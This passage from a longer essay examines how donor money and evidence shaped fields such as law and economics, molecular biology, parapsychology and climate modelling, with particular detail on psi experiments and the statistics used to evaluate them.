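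The success of law and economics may not be permanent. In *Contemporary Law and Economics*, Chilton, Macey and Versteeg (2026) defend the field against a newer movement, law and political economy, that they think has misrepresented it, and they propose a way to make it relevant again.

### A course with a comparison group

Manne's course for federal judges is the best evidence of what a donor-funded programme can change. It began in 1976, lasted two weeks, and took place at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid. Manne recalled that he asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing the course's relevance to antitrust law, and that all of them gave it. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

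Judges who sign up for an economics course may already think like economists, so comparing them with untrained judges would be misleading. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) instead mostly compared judges who had all attended, but in different years. They looked at whether each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to those of colleagues on the same court in the same year. The year in which a judge got a place was partly chance, because the course admitted judges in order of application and was full for most of its first decade.

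After the course, appeals court judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges who had taken the course became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The effect on prison sentences was weaker for drug crimes, which fits the teaching, since one of the lecturers, the economist Milton Friedman, favoured legalising drugs.

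In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already changing in the years before they took the course, so some may have enrolled because they were becoming more conservative. The effect on language also faded, and it disappeared when Ash and colleagues included judges who never attended. They think those judges were learning economics elsewhere. If so, the course mainly sped up a change that was already under way, at least in language.

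The study also measures how judges ruled, not whether legal scholars accepted the field. A two-week course could make judges tougher on regulators without persuading any law professors that the economics was sound.

### Molecular biology

The Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology was a much larger programme, and historians have argued about it for decades. Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. He believed biology would gain most from the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry, and he called this work "molecular biology" in the foundation's 1938 annual report. He funded fellowships, long-running grants to laboratories, and expensive equipment, such as machines that separate large molecules by spinning them at great speed. The historian Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), put the spending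 in the United States at about $25 million between 1932 and 1959.

Weaver's grants went to scientists including Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology, who worked out basic structures of proteins, and Max Perutz at Cambridge, who worked on haemoglobin. In the 1970s the historian Robert Kohler described Weaver as an unusually active manager of research who helped draw physical scientists into biology. Pnina Abir-Am challenged this favourable picture in 1982, arguing that the foundation had mostly moved physicists' techniques into biology and that its officers were poor at recognising new ideas. Other historians replied in Weaver's defence. Kay thought Weaver's influence was large but not neutral, because the foundation favoured a view of life that suited its hopes of managing human behaviour.

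Several people who won Nobel Prizes for work in molecular biology had received Rockefeller money, but they might have succeeded without it, because Weaver looked for able people in strong laboratories, and such people often find money somewhere. By the time James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA at Cambridge in 1953, the British government's Medical Research Council was paying for Perutz's unit, where Crick worked. Weaver's support probably mattered most in the 1930s, when few other funders would pay for a chemist to study living things.

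### How much did the money matter?

The three fields have several things in common.

| | Bioethics | Law and economics | Molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | A subject that doctors had neglected | Areas of law that economists had not yet analysed | Problems between biology, chemistry and physics |
| Prestigious hosts | Georgetown and Harvard | Chicago, Yale and Harvard | The California Institute of Technology and Cambridge |
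| Outside demand | Congress, courts and hospitals | Law schools and judges | Biologists and doctors who wanted to understand proteins and genes |
| Later payers | Medical schools and hospitals | Law schools | Government research agencies |

These conditions probably helped, but three successes are not enough to show which of them were necessary. Law and society also had prestigious hosts and interested law schools, but it fared worse. Some of the conditions may also have resulted from the fields' success. For example, government agencies took over the cost of molecular biology partly because the research had begun to work.

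Like strategic management, these fields did not have to persuade outsiders that their subjects existed. Donors have also kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for decades, but outsiders doubt that either can work, and both have stayed small.

The size of the spending does not explain much either. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on geriatrics, the medical care of old people, by 2012. Even adjusted for inflation, that is several times what the early bioethics donors spent, and geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and societies when the foundation turned to it in the early 1980s. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the grants made American geriatrics grow faster, but finds it hard to say how efficient they were. Much of the money went to training doctors and nurses, which costs more than supporting a few dozen philosophers.

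Conservative donors in law had mixed results with the same kind of funding. They spent millions on law firms to bring cases for conservative causes. The first generation of these firms, organised by region and close to local businesses, achieved little. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised the firms in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and many donors changed their approach. Later firms, organised around particular legal issues, won important cases in the Supreme Court. These were campaigning organisations, not research fields, but the comparison suggests that what donors fund can matter more than how much they give.

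Historians of these fields mostly have to judge what would have happened without the donors from participants' recollections and the order of events. Participants tend to remember the grants that paid their salaries, and the order of events is ambiguous because a shrewd donor picks fields that are about to grow. The study of judges avoids part of this problem by using a queue for places. Funders could do something similar by awarding some fellowships by lottery among good applicants, or by keeping records of the universities that narrowly missed a centre. The Olin Foundation's grants would have suited a comparison between law schools that got a programme and similar schools that did not. Muehlhauser's account includes no such comparison, so the claim that the money made law and economics mainstream rests on the field becoming mainstream soon afterwards.

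## Why did parapsychology stay on the margins?

Parapsychologists study supposed abilities such as telepathy, clairvoyance (perceiving hidden things) and precognition (perceiving future events), which they call "psi". They had most of what donors funded for bioethics and for law and economics: a laboratory at a good university, a journal, a learned society and decades of private money. They also met Frickel and Gross's conditions for a successful movement fairly well. William James and Gardner Murphy, two eminent American psychologists, each served as president of both the American Psychological Association and the Society for Psychical Research, a British body that has investigated such claims since 1882. Yet few universities employ anyone to study psi, and most psychologists do not believe it exists.

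### Laboratory, journal and society

J. B. Rhine, a botanist by training, began testing people for what he called extrasensory perception at Duke University around 1930. William McDougall, the well-known psychologist who headed Duke's psychology department, supported him. Rhine wanted a journal because he thought it would bring mainstream recognition, according to a history in an anniversary supplement of the Journal of Parapsychology (2018). The journal started in 1937 with money from Alice Crunden and then Charles Ozanne, who also gave the laboratory considerable sums.

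Murphy, the journal's intended editor, withdrew because he thought the papers for the next issue were too weak. Psychologists were still willing to examine the field, and in 1938 the American Psychological Association held a symposium on methods in ESP research. In January 1939 Murphy returned as co-editor with a review board of eleven psychologists, and that year's first issue included articles critical of the research. The arrangement did not last, the editors could not persuade psychologists to publish in the journal, and parapsychologists went on judging mainly one another's work.

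Larger gifts came later. Chester Carlson, who invented the photocopying process behind Xerox, died in 1968 and left $1 million to the University of Virginia for the psychiatrist Ian Stevenson's research on children who seemed to remember earlier lives. In 1979 James S. McDonnell, chairman of the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, gave $500,000 for a laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis (*McDonnell Establishes Laboratory for Psychic Research*, PSI News, 1979). The writer Arthur Koestler, who died in 1983, left roughly £1 million for a chair in parapsychology at a British university. Several universities declined it before Edinburgh accepted, and the psychologist Robert Morris took up the post in 1985. The Bial Foundation, which a Portuguese drug company set up in 1994, funds parapsychology alongside more conventional research on the mind and body.

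Peter Phillips, a tenured physicist, had given up parapsychology in 1976 because he saw little prospect that mainstream science would accept it, according to Pari Publishing's *Peter R Phillips*. McDonnell's gift drew him back when the university needed a director for the new laboratory. But the laboratory had money for only five years, McDonnell died early in that period, and it closed when the money ran out. Duke did not keep Rhine's laboratory either. As Rhine neared retirement in the 1960s, he moved the work to a private foundation off campus.

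Bioethicists survived the loss of their first donors because medical schools and hospitals needed them. Parapsychologists had only one comparable customer, the American intelligence agencies, which from the 1970s paid for research on "remote viewing", the supposed psychic ability to describe distant places. In 1995 the statistician Jessica Utts and the psychologist Ray Hyman reviewed the results for the government. Utts thought the research had demonstrated psychic ability, Hyman disagreed, and the government closed the programme.

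The field's greatest formal success came in 1969, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), the country's main general scientific society, admitted the Parapsychological Association as an affiliate. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had spoken up for it. Affiliation links societies without endorsing their findings, but the parapsychologist Douglas Dean subtitled his report on the campaign "Parapsychology is now a Recognized Science", according to a contents page of Mindfield, the Parapsychological Association's bulletin.

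As a member of the AAAS board, the physicist John Wheeler had voted against admitting the Parapsychological Association as an affiliate. In January 1979 he gave a talk on quantum measurement at the society's annual meeting, where he shared a panel with three researchers who believed in psi. He added an appendix to his paper, "Drive the Pseudos Out of the Workshop of Science", which The New York Review of Books printed that May. Wheeler objected that the words "AAAS-Affiliate" gave parapsychologists' fund-raising an air of legitimacy, though he did not want to stop anyone from studying psi or raising money for it. He asked parapsychologists to produce "one or two or three battle-tested findings" as a condition of membership. This was boundary-work, but a field with solid results could have passed Wheeler's test.

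Physicists and others who had their own quantum theories of psi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that only further experiments could decide the matter. Wheeler's campaign to have the American Association for the Advancement of Science expel the Parapsychological Association failed, and Discover's *American Association for the Advancement of PseudoScience* describes the failure with regret. The Parapsychological Association was still an affiliate in 2019.

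Wheeler also roughly estimated the field's income at $4 million a year, supposing that about 200 people worked on psi at an average cost of $20,000 each. He allowed for anything from $1 million to $20 million. At $4 million a year, parapsychologists would have taken about five years to match the early spending that Muehlhauser guesses did much to establish bioethics. Wheeler was hostile to parapsychology, but even his lowest figure makes it hard to blame the field's marginal position simply on a lack of money.

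### Guessing cards

Rhine's standard test used a pack of 25 cards, five for each of five symbols, so random guessing gets five right on average. In *Extra-Sensory Perception* (1934), Rhine reported more than 85,000 guesses, with an average of about seven right in 25. Luck cannot explain two extra hits per pack over that many guesses, so critics looked for ordinary ways the subjects could have learned what the cards were. In some early tests, the subject sat near the cards and might have seen marks on their backs or picked up cues from the experimenter.

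Rhine's group put more distance between the person guessing the cards and the person handling them. In the best-known series, in 1933 and 1934, a student named Hubert Pearce guessed cards that Rhine's assistant J. G. Pratt was handling in another building. Pearce got 558 right out of 1,850, when chance would give 370. The standard deviation for that many guesses is √(1,850 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 17, so he scored roughly eleven standard deviations above chance. In the 1960s the British psychologist C. E. M. Hansel pointed out that nobody had watched Pearce, who could have left his building and looked into Pratt's room. Hansel had no evidence that Pearce did so, but the improbability of scoring that high by luck doesn't show that cheating was unlikely.

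Independent replications would have answered Hansel better than more calculations. W. S. Cox at Princeton had tested 132 people in 1936, recording 25,064 guesses, and found no evidence of ESP. Attempts at several other psychology departments also failed. Rhine did respond to criticism by tightening his methods, and in 1940 he and his colleagues published a book that pooled sixty years of ESP results. Etzel Cardeña, the editor of the Journal of Parapsychology supplement, calls it the first systematic use of meta-analysis, the statistical combination of many studies.

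Rhine also had a policy of not publishing papers that failed to support psi, until people within the field challenged it. Anyone who read only his journal would have had a misleading idea of how often the experiments worked. In 1974 colleagues caught Walter Levy, the young director Rhine had chosen to run his institute, faking data, and Rhine made the fraud public.

### The magicians in St. Louis

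James Randi, a stage magician who campaigned against psychic claims, tested the researchers at the McDonnell laboratory by having two young magicians, Steve Shaw and Mike Edwards, pose as people who could bend metal with their minds. *Project Alpha*, in The Skeptic's Dictionary, reports that they were 18 and 17 when the project began and that they fooled the scientists for four years, through more than 160 hours of experiments.

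The laboratory's director gives a different account in his introduction to Phillips (2015), *The Project Alpha Papers*, a collection of documents on the affair. He accepts that the pair deceived his staff at first, often with simple misdirection. After talking to Randi and hearing rumours of a trick, the staff added words such as "apparently" to a paper on their apparent successes, which the laboratory presented in August 1981. That summer they also took Randi's advice on controls. The two young men produced no psychic effects in the stricter experiments that followed, and the staff stopped working with them in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax at a press conference in January 1983.

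Most of the press coverage left out the later experiments. An editorial in Discover magazine called parapsychologists' work poorly controlled and suggested that the AAAS expel them. Phillips has a fair complaint, since scientists in every field make mistakes and correct them. But the correction depended on an outsider who already knew how the trick worked. The sociologist Harry Collins suggested a more orderly way to use such knowledge, in which parapsychologists would publish their procedures and challenge magicians to beat them.

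To sceptics, the loss of the effect under better controls was familiar. In the same period, the psychologist James Alcock reviewed the field's recent results in *Parapsychology's Past Eight Years* (1984) and concluded that the "long-sought reliable demonstration is as elusive as ever".

### The ganzfeld experiments

By then many parapsychologists had moved from card-guessing to the ganzfeld experiment (German for "whole field"), which they thought was closer to how people experience telepathy. It was based on the idea that psi is a weak signal that ordinary sensation drowns out. A receiver lies back under red light with halved ping-pong balls over the eyes and white noise playing through headphones. For about half an hour the receiver describes whatever comes to mind, while a sender in another room concentrates on a randomly chosen picture or video clip. The receiver then sees four pictures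 or clips, including the sender's, and judges how well each fits. The trial is a hit if the receiver ranks the sender's first, so guessing would produce hits about 25% of the time.

*Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) describes the first big argument over these experiments. Hyman examined 42 studies from 1974 to 1981 and found that many researchers scored their sessions in several ways and could have chosen whichever gave the best result. He also found that six of the eight studies with fewer than 20 sessions reported significant results, even though small studies should reach significance less often. He suspected that some researchers ran a few trial sessions and called them a study only if they went well.

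Charles Honorton, a parapsychologist who had run several of the experiments, agreed about the multiple scoring. He applied one measure, the hit rate, to the 28 studies that had reported it and found a combined rate of 38%. Twelve of the 28 were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce one or two. He estimated that it would take 423 unpublished failures to cancel the result, about fifteen for every published study.

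In 1986 Hyman and Honorton agreed in a joint statement, republished as Hyman and Honorton (2018), that selective reporting and multiple analysis could not reasonably explain the overall effect. They still disagreed about whether it was evidence for psi, and said that the verdict should wait for experiments by more people under stricter standards, which they described.

Honorton's next experiments, funded partly by McDonnell's foundation, followed these rules and used a computer to choose the targets and record the judgements. Eleven such studies gave a hit rate of 32.2%. Bem and Honorton published them in *Psychological Bulletin*, one of psychology's leading journals. Hyman accepted that the studies met most of the agreed standards, but he saw inconsistencies that made him doubt that others would get the same result.

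Follow-up research settled little, as Tressoldi and Storm (2024) recount in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. In 1999 the psychologists Julie Milton and Richard Wiseman combined 30 newer studies and found an effect of almost zero. Utts counted individual sessions in the same studies and found 327 hits in 1,198, or 27%, which was barely significant. Later reviews by supporters found clearer effects. Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues reanalysed one of these reviews and agreed that the data favoured an effect over pure chance, but thought faulty randomisation might be responsible, which supporters also disputed.

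Tressoldi and Storm, who believe in psi, combined 113 results from 1974 to 2020. They found a small average effect that did not decline over time and remained after several statistical checks for publication bias. But the typical experiment had only about 43 sessions. A hit rate measured in 43 sessions has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 43), or 6.6 percentage points, and the average result was 6.8 points above chance, so a single experiment of that size is unlikely to detect such an effect.

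They advise researchers to run at least 245 sessions, which would give an 80% chance of a significant result. That number fits the raw average of 6.8 points but not the pooled effect, which they put at about 0.08 on a scale where the expected score in standard errors is the effect times the square root of the number of sessions. An 80% chance of passing the usual one-sided test requires an expected score of about 2.49, so

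N = (2.49 / 0.08)² ≈ 970 sessions.

At more than an hour each, that is a big job for a field with few staff.

The ganzfeld results are parapsychology's best evidence, but they are still not good evidence, because pooling many small, imperfect studies does not make up for the lack of a large, good one. Pooling reduces random error, but a bias that many of the studies share remains in the average. Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016), in *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, simulated researchers who bend the rules in common ways, such as stopping when the results look good. These habits could inflate the ganzfeld effect, but did not account for all of it in the simulation. However, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, note that about 40% of the studies in the latest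 review had not been peer reviewed, and that most were exploratory.

### Bem's nine experiments

Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist at Cornell University, drew much more attention in 2011, when the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal, published nine of his experiments, with more than a thousand participants in all. Most of them tested a standard psychological effect with the order of events reversed. In one, people took a memory test and then practised some of the words from it. Bem reported that they had done better on the test with the words they later practised. Eight of the nine experiments gave a statistically significant result.

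In the first experiment, people saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the side only after the guess. When the picture was erotic, people chose correctly in 828 of 1,560 trials, or 53.1%. With other pictures they did no better than chance.

Bem had used the ordinary methods of his discipline, and this alarmed many psychologists more than the claim itself. If those methods could show that people sense the future, they could show almost anything. Suppose that a researcher tries five independent analyses on data that contain no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance that at least one looks significant is

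1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012, *Failing the Future*) repeated Bem's memory experiment three times, with 150 people in total, and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected theirs because it did not publish straight replications. It later published seven experiments by Jeff Galak and colleagues, with more than 3,000 people, which also found practically no effect. These results did not persuade everyone. Bem and his colleagues combined other attempts in a meta-analysis that favoured precognition, and supporters could always say that a sceptic had run a failed experiment badly.

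### The Transparent Psi Project

Ritchie and colleagues had preregistered their studies, publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration prevents researchers from trying several analyses and presenting the successful one as the original plan. In a "registered report", a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the outcome, so disappointing results are still published. Neither practice shows that the experiment was run as planned.

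Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, also tried to close that gap. Their Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's first experiment because it had produced the largest effect in his meta-analysis. They spent about nine months agreeing on the plan with 29 experts, of whom 15 accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 did not, and Bem took part in the process. Psychologists call this kind of study, designed jointly by opponents, an adversarial collaboration.

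The panel fixed the stopping points, the tests and the wording of the conclusion for each possible result. The project could declare for either side only if all four main statistical tests agreed. Ten laboratories in nine countries took part, and their experimenters had to film a practice session first. The project's leaders rejected 20 of the 47 films, often for small mistakes in the instructions. The software ran on a central server and sent each batch of guesses straight to a public archive, where anyone could watch the results come in. Three outside auditors checked the procedure, data and software.

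The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses in trials with erotic pictures and got 49.89% right. All four tests favoured chance at the first stopping point. The main weakness was that nobody could prove every participant was a real person making real guesses. But fake participants could have hidden an effect, not created one.

It takes a short calculation to see how far this result is from Bem's. The standard error of a hit rate near 50% is √(0.25 / N), where N is the number of trials. That gives 1.266 percentage points for Bem and 0.257 for the Transparent Psi Project. The gap between 53.08% and 49.89% is 3.19 points, and its standard error combines the two:

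√(1.266² + 0.257²) = 1.292

3.19 / 1.292 ≈ 2.5

The two results are therefore about 2.5 standard errors apart. The gap is this small because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from Bem's small sample. The Transparent Psi Project's result is 12 of its own standard errors below Bem's 53.08%, which rules out a true rate anywhere near his figure. The result is weaker evidence against tiny effects, such as a true rate of 50.2%, as Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge.

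Walleczek and colleagues then ran a larger online version of the experiment with 26,483 people. Their first study again found no precognition, but in the standard sessions people scored slightly below chance. They preregistered a bigger study to test whether this would recur, and it did. In a third, even bigger study, it disappeared. A random number generator that guessed in place of the participants scored at chance throughout, so the equipment was probably sound.

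| Experiment | Erotic-picture trials | Correct guesses | Standard errors from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bem, 2011 | 1,560 | 53.08% | +2.4 |
| Transparent Psi Project | 37,836 | 49.89% | −0.4 |
| Walleczek and colleagues, first study, standard sessions | 37,836 | 49.48% | −2.0 |
| The same study, mixed sessions | 37,836 | 50.10% | +0.4 |
| Second study | 127,000 | 49.65% | −2.5 |
| Third study | 217,800 | 50.07% | +0.7 |

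The second study's result was about as many standard errors from chance as Bem's, but in the opposite direction. Walleczek and colleagues discuss the possibility that people were using precognition to avoid the pictures, but they think a statistical fluke or some other flaw in method is more plausible. Together, the 420,472 trials from their three studies give a hit rate of 49.89%, which is 1.4 standard errors below 50% and ordinary for random guessing.

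### No effect, or no fair hearing?

Alcock and Hyman think parapsychology remained marginal because its experiments do not give repeatable results. Some sociologists have placed more weight on judgements that scientists made before looking at the evidence. In *The Construction of the Paranormal* (1979), Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch wrote that much of the case against parapsychology was made in popular magazines, gossip and personal remarks, rather than in the experiments and journal articles where scientists are supposed to settle disputes. They noted that critics accused researchers of fraud without evidence and linked them to occultists. Some fraud accusations are impossible to answer, as Pearce's defenders found, because a critic can always imagine another way to cheat.

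Surveys also suggest that some scientists had prejudged the field. James McClenon's *Deviant Science* (1984) found that fewer than 30% of the AAAS council and committee members surveyed thought ESP an established fact or a likely possibility. In an earlier survey of more than 1,100 American professors, which Bem and Honorton cite, 34% of psychologists called ESP impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors. Psychologists may not have known the research, since only one of 64 introductory textbooks mentioned the ganzfeld procedure. Young researchers also had reason to avoid the field. Michael Thalbourne, who ran the stricter experiments in St. Louis, had heard from his doctoral supervisor that a parapsychologist would not have an easy life.

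The same survey is evidence against the idea that scientists in general had closed their minds, because 55% of the natural scientists thought ESP was established or likely. Psychologists were more skeptical, perhaps to protect their discipline's reputation, but they also knew best how such experiments go wrong.

The most recent dispute is the clearest case of critics judging parapsychology before examining its evidence. Cardeña reviewed the experimental evidence in *American Psychologist* in 2018 and argued that it was comparable to the evidence for accepted psychological effects. Arthur Reber and Alcock answered in the same journal that psi cannot exist because it would break basic principles of physics, such as the rule that causes come before their effects, so they saw no need to go through the data. Cardeña complained in his reply, *The Data Are Irrelevant*, that scientists cannot dismiss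 results they refuse to examine.

A low prior estimate can be reasonable, but an estimate of zero cannot be changed by evidence. In Bayesian statistics, the odds that someone should give a claim after seeing the data are their prior odds times the Bayes factor, which measures how much better the claim predicts the data than its rival does. Rouder and colleagues found a Bayes factor of 330 in favour of an effect in one set of ganzfeld studies. Someone who began with even odds would end at 330 to 1 in favour. Someone who began at one in a million would end at about one in 3,000, and would rightly look for a flaw in the randomisation before believing in telepathy. Reber and Alcock in effect start at zero, so no experiment could change their minds, which is the attitude that Collins and Pinch described.

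Some defenders of psi have protected their claim from contrary evidence by suggesting that a sceptical experimenter's own psi can suppress the effect, or that some people score below chance and cancel out those who score above it. Kekecs and colleagues looked for such patterns and found that participants did no better with experimenters who believed in the paranormal, and that people who scored well on half of their trials did not score well on the other half.

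The order of events mostly favours Alcock and Hyman. Psychologists held a symposium on Rhine's methods and reviewed papers for his journal before they lost interest, the AAAS admitted parapsychologists, and leading journals published both the ganzfeld results and Bem's. In each case, scientists gave the field a hearing first, and the effect then shrank or vanished when other people tested it. Prejudice also cannot explain a hit rate of 49.89% in an experiment that Bem and 14 other proponents helped to plan. It may well explain why so few people did this work, and why a test this good did not appear until twelve years after Bem's paper. The lack of a repeatable effect is probably the main reason the field stayed on the margins, and hostility isolated it more than the evidence warranted.

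### The field now, and what others took from it

Parapsychology has survived on a small scale. Edinburgh still has its Koestler unit, the University of Virginia still has the research group that Carlson's bequest helped to support, and the Rhine Research Center, now an independent charity, publishes the *Journal of Parapsychology*. The Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia lists a dozen or so other North American organisations and programmes, several of which have closed. Bierman and colleagues cite an estimate that serious parapsychologists' publications over 150 years equal about three months of experimental psychology today. Parapsychologists are excluded most from academic posts and public grants. Mainstream journals will publish well-designed work on psi, as *PLOS ONE* did with the three online studies in November 2025, but the best of this work now counts against the effects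 that had given parapsychologists hope.

The disputes did improve methods elsewhere. In 1975, when few scientific societies worried about the problem, the Parapsychological Association adopted a policy against reporting only positive results. In the same decade, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* began reviewing some study plans before researchers had any data, an early version of the registered report. Wiseman, Caroline Watt and Diana Kornbrot compared the journal's papers in 2019 and found that significant results were much rarer in the studies reviewed in advance. Researchers had chosen whether to register, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

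Bem's paper came out when psychologists were starting to worry about results that nobody could repeat, and Kekecs and colleagues say the argument over it had a defining effect on the reforms of the following decade, including preregistration and open data. They also suggest that parapsychology could be useful even if psi does not exist. In that case, its century of positive findings would show how much apparent evidence ordinary research habits can produce without a real effect, and researchers in other fields have the same habits.

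The Bial Foundation, which had long paid for research on psi, gave €43,000 towards the Transparent Psi Project, though the laboratories also relied on much unpaid work. Afterwards, Kekecs and colleagues asked members of the participating laboratories which of the project's methods they would use again. Nearly all said they were very likely to preregister their studies and share their materials, but at least half thought they were unlikely to bring in outside auditors.

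## How did climate modelling become trusted?

Climate modellers calculate the average behaviour of the atmosphere and oceans from the laws of physics, usually on large computers. In the 1950s the field had only a few modellers, and many meteorologists doubted that anyone could compute a climate. In 2021 Syukuro Manabe, one of the field's founders, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. Governments paid for most of the work from the start, so the field had no seed donor.

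### Who paid

Before the Second World War hardly any institution paid for research on climate change as such, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), an essay by the historian Spencer Weart. The Cold War brought money, though not because the armed forces worried about warming. In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was using early computers to simulate nuclear explosions, began to argue that computers could also forecast the weather. The US Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force gave him grants to hire meteorologists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They wanted better forecasts, and von Neumann also warned that an enemy might learn to use the climate as a weapon.

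Later laboratories depended on public money too. The Weather Bureau started a modelling group in 1955, which became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado followed in 1960, with money from the National Science Foundation. Federal spending on meteorological research, adjusted for inflation, rose sixfold between 1958 and 1967. *History of climate modeling* (Edwards, 2011) describes military agencies and civilian weather services as heavy supporters of the first computer forecasts.

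Some research on carbon dioxide was a sideline to this work. The physicist Gilbert Plass studied how infrared rays pass through air, which mattered for heat-seeking missiles, and in the evenings he wrote up the consequences for the climate. Weart (1997) calls the discovery of global warming "a byproduct of work aimed at entirely different questions".

Climate modelling therefore does not fit the usual picture of a donor-seeded field, although private money helped pay for some meetings and some of the measurements that modellers came to rely on. In March 1963 the Conservation Foundation, an American charity, brought six experts to New York to discuss rising carbon dioxide. They concluded that burning all known fossil fuels within 500 years would quadruple the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and warm the planet by 7°C. DeSmog's *1963 Conference Put Carbon Dioxide and Climate Change in the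 Spotlight* (2024) reports that the foundation arranged to mail 700 copies of the experts' report, and that officials in the US health department copied passages into a draft of their own in 1964. Two Rockefeller foundations had given the charity $35,000 in 1962, and three oil companies had given $4,500 between them, all for its general work.

In July 1970 Carroll Wilson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathered about seventy people for the month-long Study of Critical Environmental Problems (SCEP). Resources' *flying high into global problems* reports that both government agencies and foundations supported it. The participants attended as individuals, and Aarhus University's history of the study suggests that this freed them from official positions. A year later MIT sponsored the Study of Man's Impact on Climate (SMIC), and two Swedish academies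 hosted its 30 atmospheric scientists from 14 countries for three weeks.

Hubert Lamb founded the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in 1972 to compile records of past climates. The university credits the Wolfson Foundation with helping to establish it, and the oil companies BP and Shell were also early sponsors. According to the university's *Fifty years of the Climatic Research Unit at UEA*, people expected the unit to last only about a decade. The US Department of Energy then supported it for more than thirty years.

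The 1963, 1970 and 1971 meetings resembled the donor-funded workshops in bioethics, but governments were already paying climate modellers' salaries and buying their computers. Public money alone did not make the field credible. American intelligence agencies funded research on remote viewing, which few scientists took seriously.

### An engineer's calculation

The idea that carbon dioxide warms the planet is older than computer models. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount of the gas in the air would raise the average temperature by 5 to 6°C. Most experts had rejected the idea by the early twentieth century because they thought water vapour already absorbed the same heat.

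Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied the climate in his spare time, revived the theory that carbon dioxide warms the climate in 1938. He had newer measurements that contradicted an old objection to it. He calculated the flow of heat through an atmosphere divided into twelve layers and found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 2°C of warming. He also collected temperature records from around the world and argued that the warming had begun.

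Callendar presented this work to the Royal Meteorological Society, whose members were polite but unconvinced. George Simpson, the head of Britain's Meteorological Office, said that non-meteorologists did not realise how little one could learn about air temperatures from radiation alone. The remark was boundary-work, since it marked Callendar as an outsider, but it was also a sound objection, because rising air carries much heat upwards and Callendar had left this out. To answer Simpson, someone would have to calculate the heat carried by moving air as well as by radiation.

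### A forecast for tomorrow

The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the movement of air during the First World War. He divided Europe into cells, wrote down the pressure, wind and temperature in each, and worked out by hand how each cell would affect its neighbours. Calculating eight hours of weather took him six weeks, and the pressure change he calculated was about 150 times too large. Meteorologists gave up on the method for more than twenty years.

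Jule Charney, who led von Neumann's meteorologists, simplified the equations to remove sound waves, which had helped to ruin Richardson's sums. In 1950 Charney, von Neumann and the Norwegian meteorologist Ragnar Fjørtoft tried a forecast on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. They covered North America with 270 points about 700 kilometres apart. The computer calculated the weather at every point three hours ahead, then used the result to calculate the next three hours, until it had covered a day. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, much of it spent printing and sorting punched cards. The result was far from perfect, but close enough to the real weather for the group to continue.

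The Weather Bureau and the armed forces began issuing routine computer forecasts in May 1955. According to Edwards in *A Brief History of Atmospheric GCMs*, these took more than a decade to become more accurate than the forecasts of experienced human forecasters.

Making their errors in public helped the modellers during that decade. A forecaster who issues one forecast a day has 3,650 results after ten years, all from instruments that other people read. Nobody can quietly drop the bad days, the way J. B. Rhine dropped papers that failed to support ESP. Each error also gives the modeller something to correct by the next morning. Few young fields have a test like this. In bioethics, for example, a hospital that takes an expert's advice does not learn the next day whether it was correct.

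Frequent testing helps a field only if its claims are roughly right. Parapsychologists could check a card guess within seconds, but the effects they reported shrank as their tests improved. Computer weather forecasts got better, and by the 1970s three-day forecasts were accurate enough to be worth money to farmers, airlines and others. This built support for the balloons, satellites and computers that climate researchers also needed.

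Weather forecasting and climate modelling are different problems, however. A weather forecast depends on the exact state of the air at the start, and small errors grow until the forecast is useless after a week or two. A climate calculation depends on lasting conditions such as sunlight, mountains and the composition of the air. Forecasters can predict that Chicago will be warmer in July than in January, but not whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Accurate weather forecasts therefore show that a model's equations for wind, rain and heat work over a few days, but they don't test how it handles slow changes in the oceans or ice.

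Modellers also found some quick tests of their models. By the mid-1970s the models could reproduce the change from winter to summer, which is much larger than any change they were predicting from carbon dioxide. A better test came in June 1991, when Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and filled the upper atmosphere with a sun-blocking haze. The climate scientist James Hansen and his group at NASA published a forecast of how much different parts of the atmosphere would cool or warm over the next few years. By 1995 the measurements had matched it well.

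### Two degrees

In 1952 the climatologist Bert Bolin saw "very little hope" of deducing the global pattern of winds from the full equations. Three years later Norman Phillips produced a crude version of that pattern on a computer with about five kilobytes of memory. His model atmosphere had two layers and a grid of 17 by 16 points, and wrapped around like a cylinder. He heated one side, let the model settle for 130 simulated days, then ran it for another month. A jet stream and a realistic travelling storm system appeared, although he had written neither into the equations.

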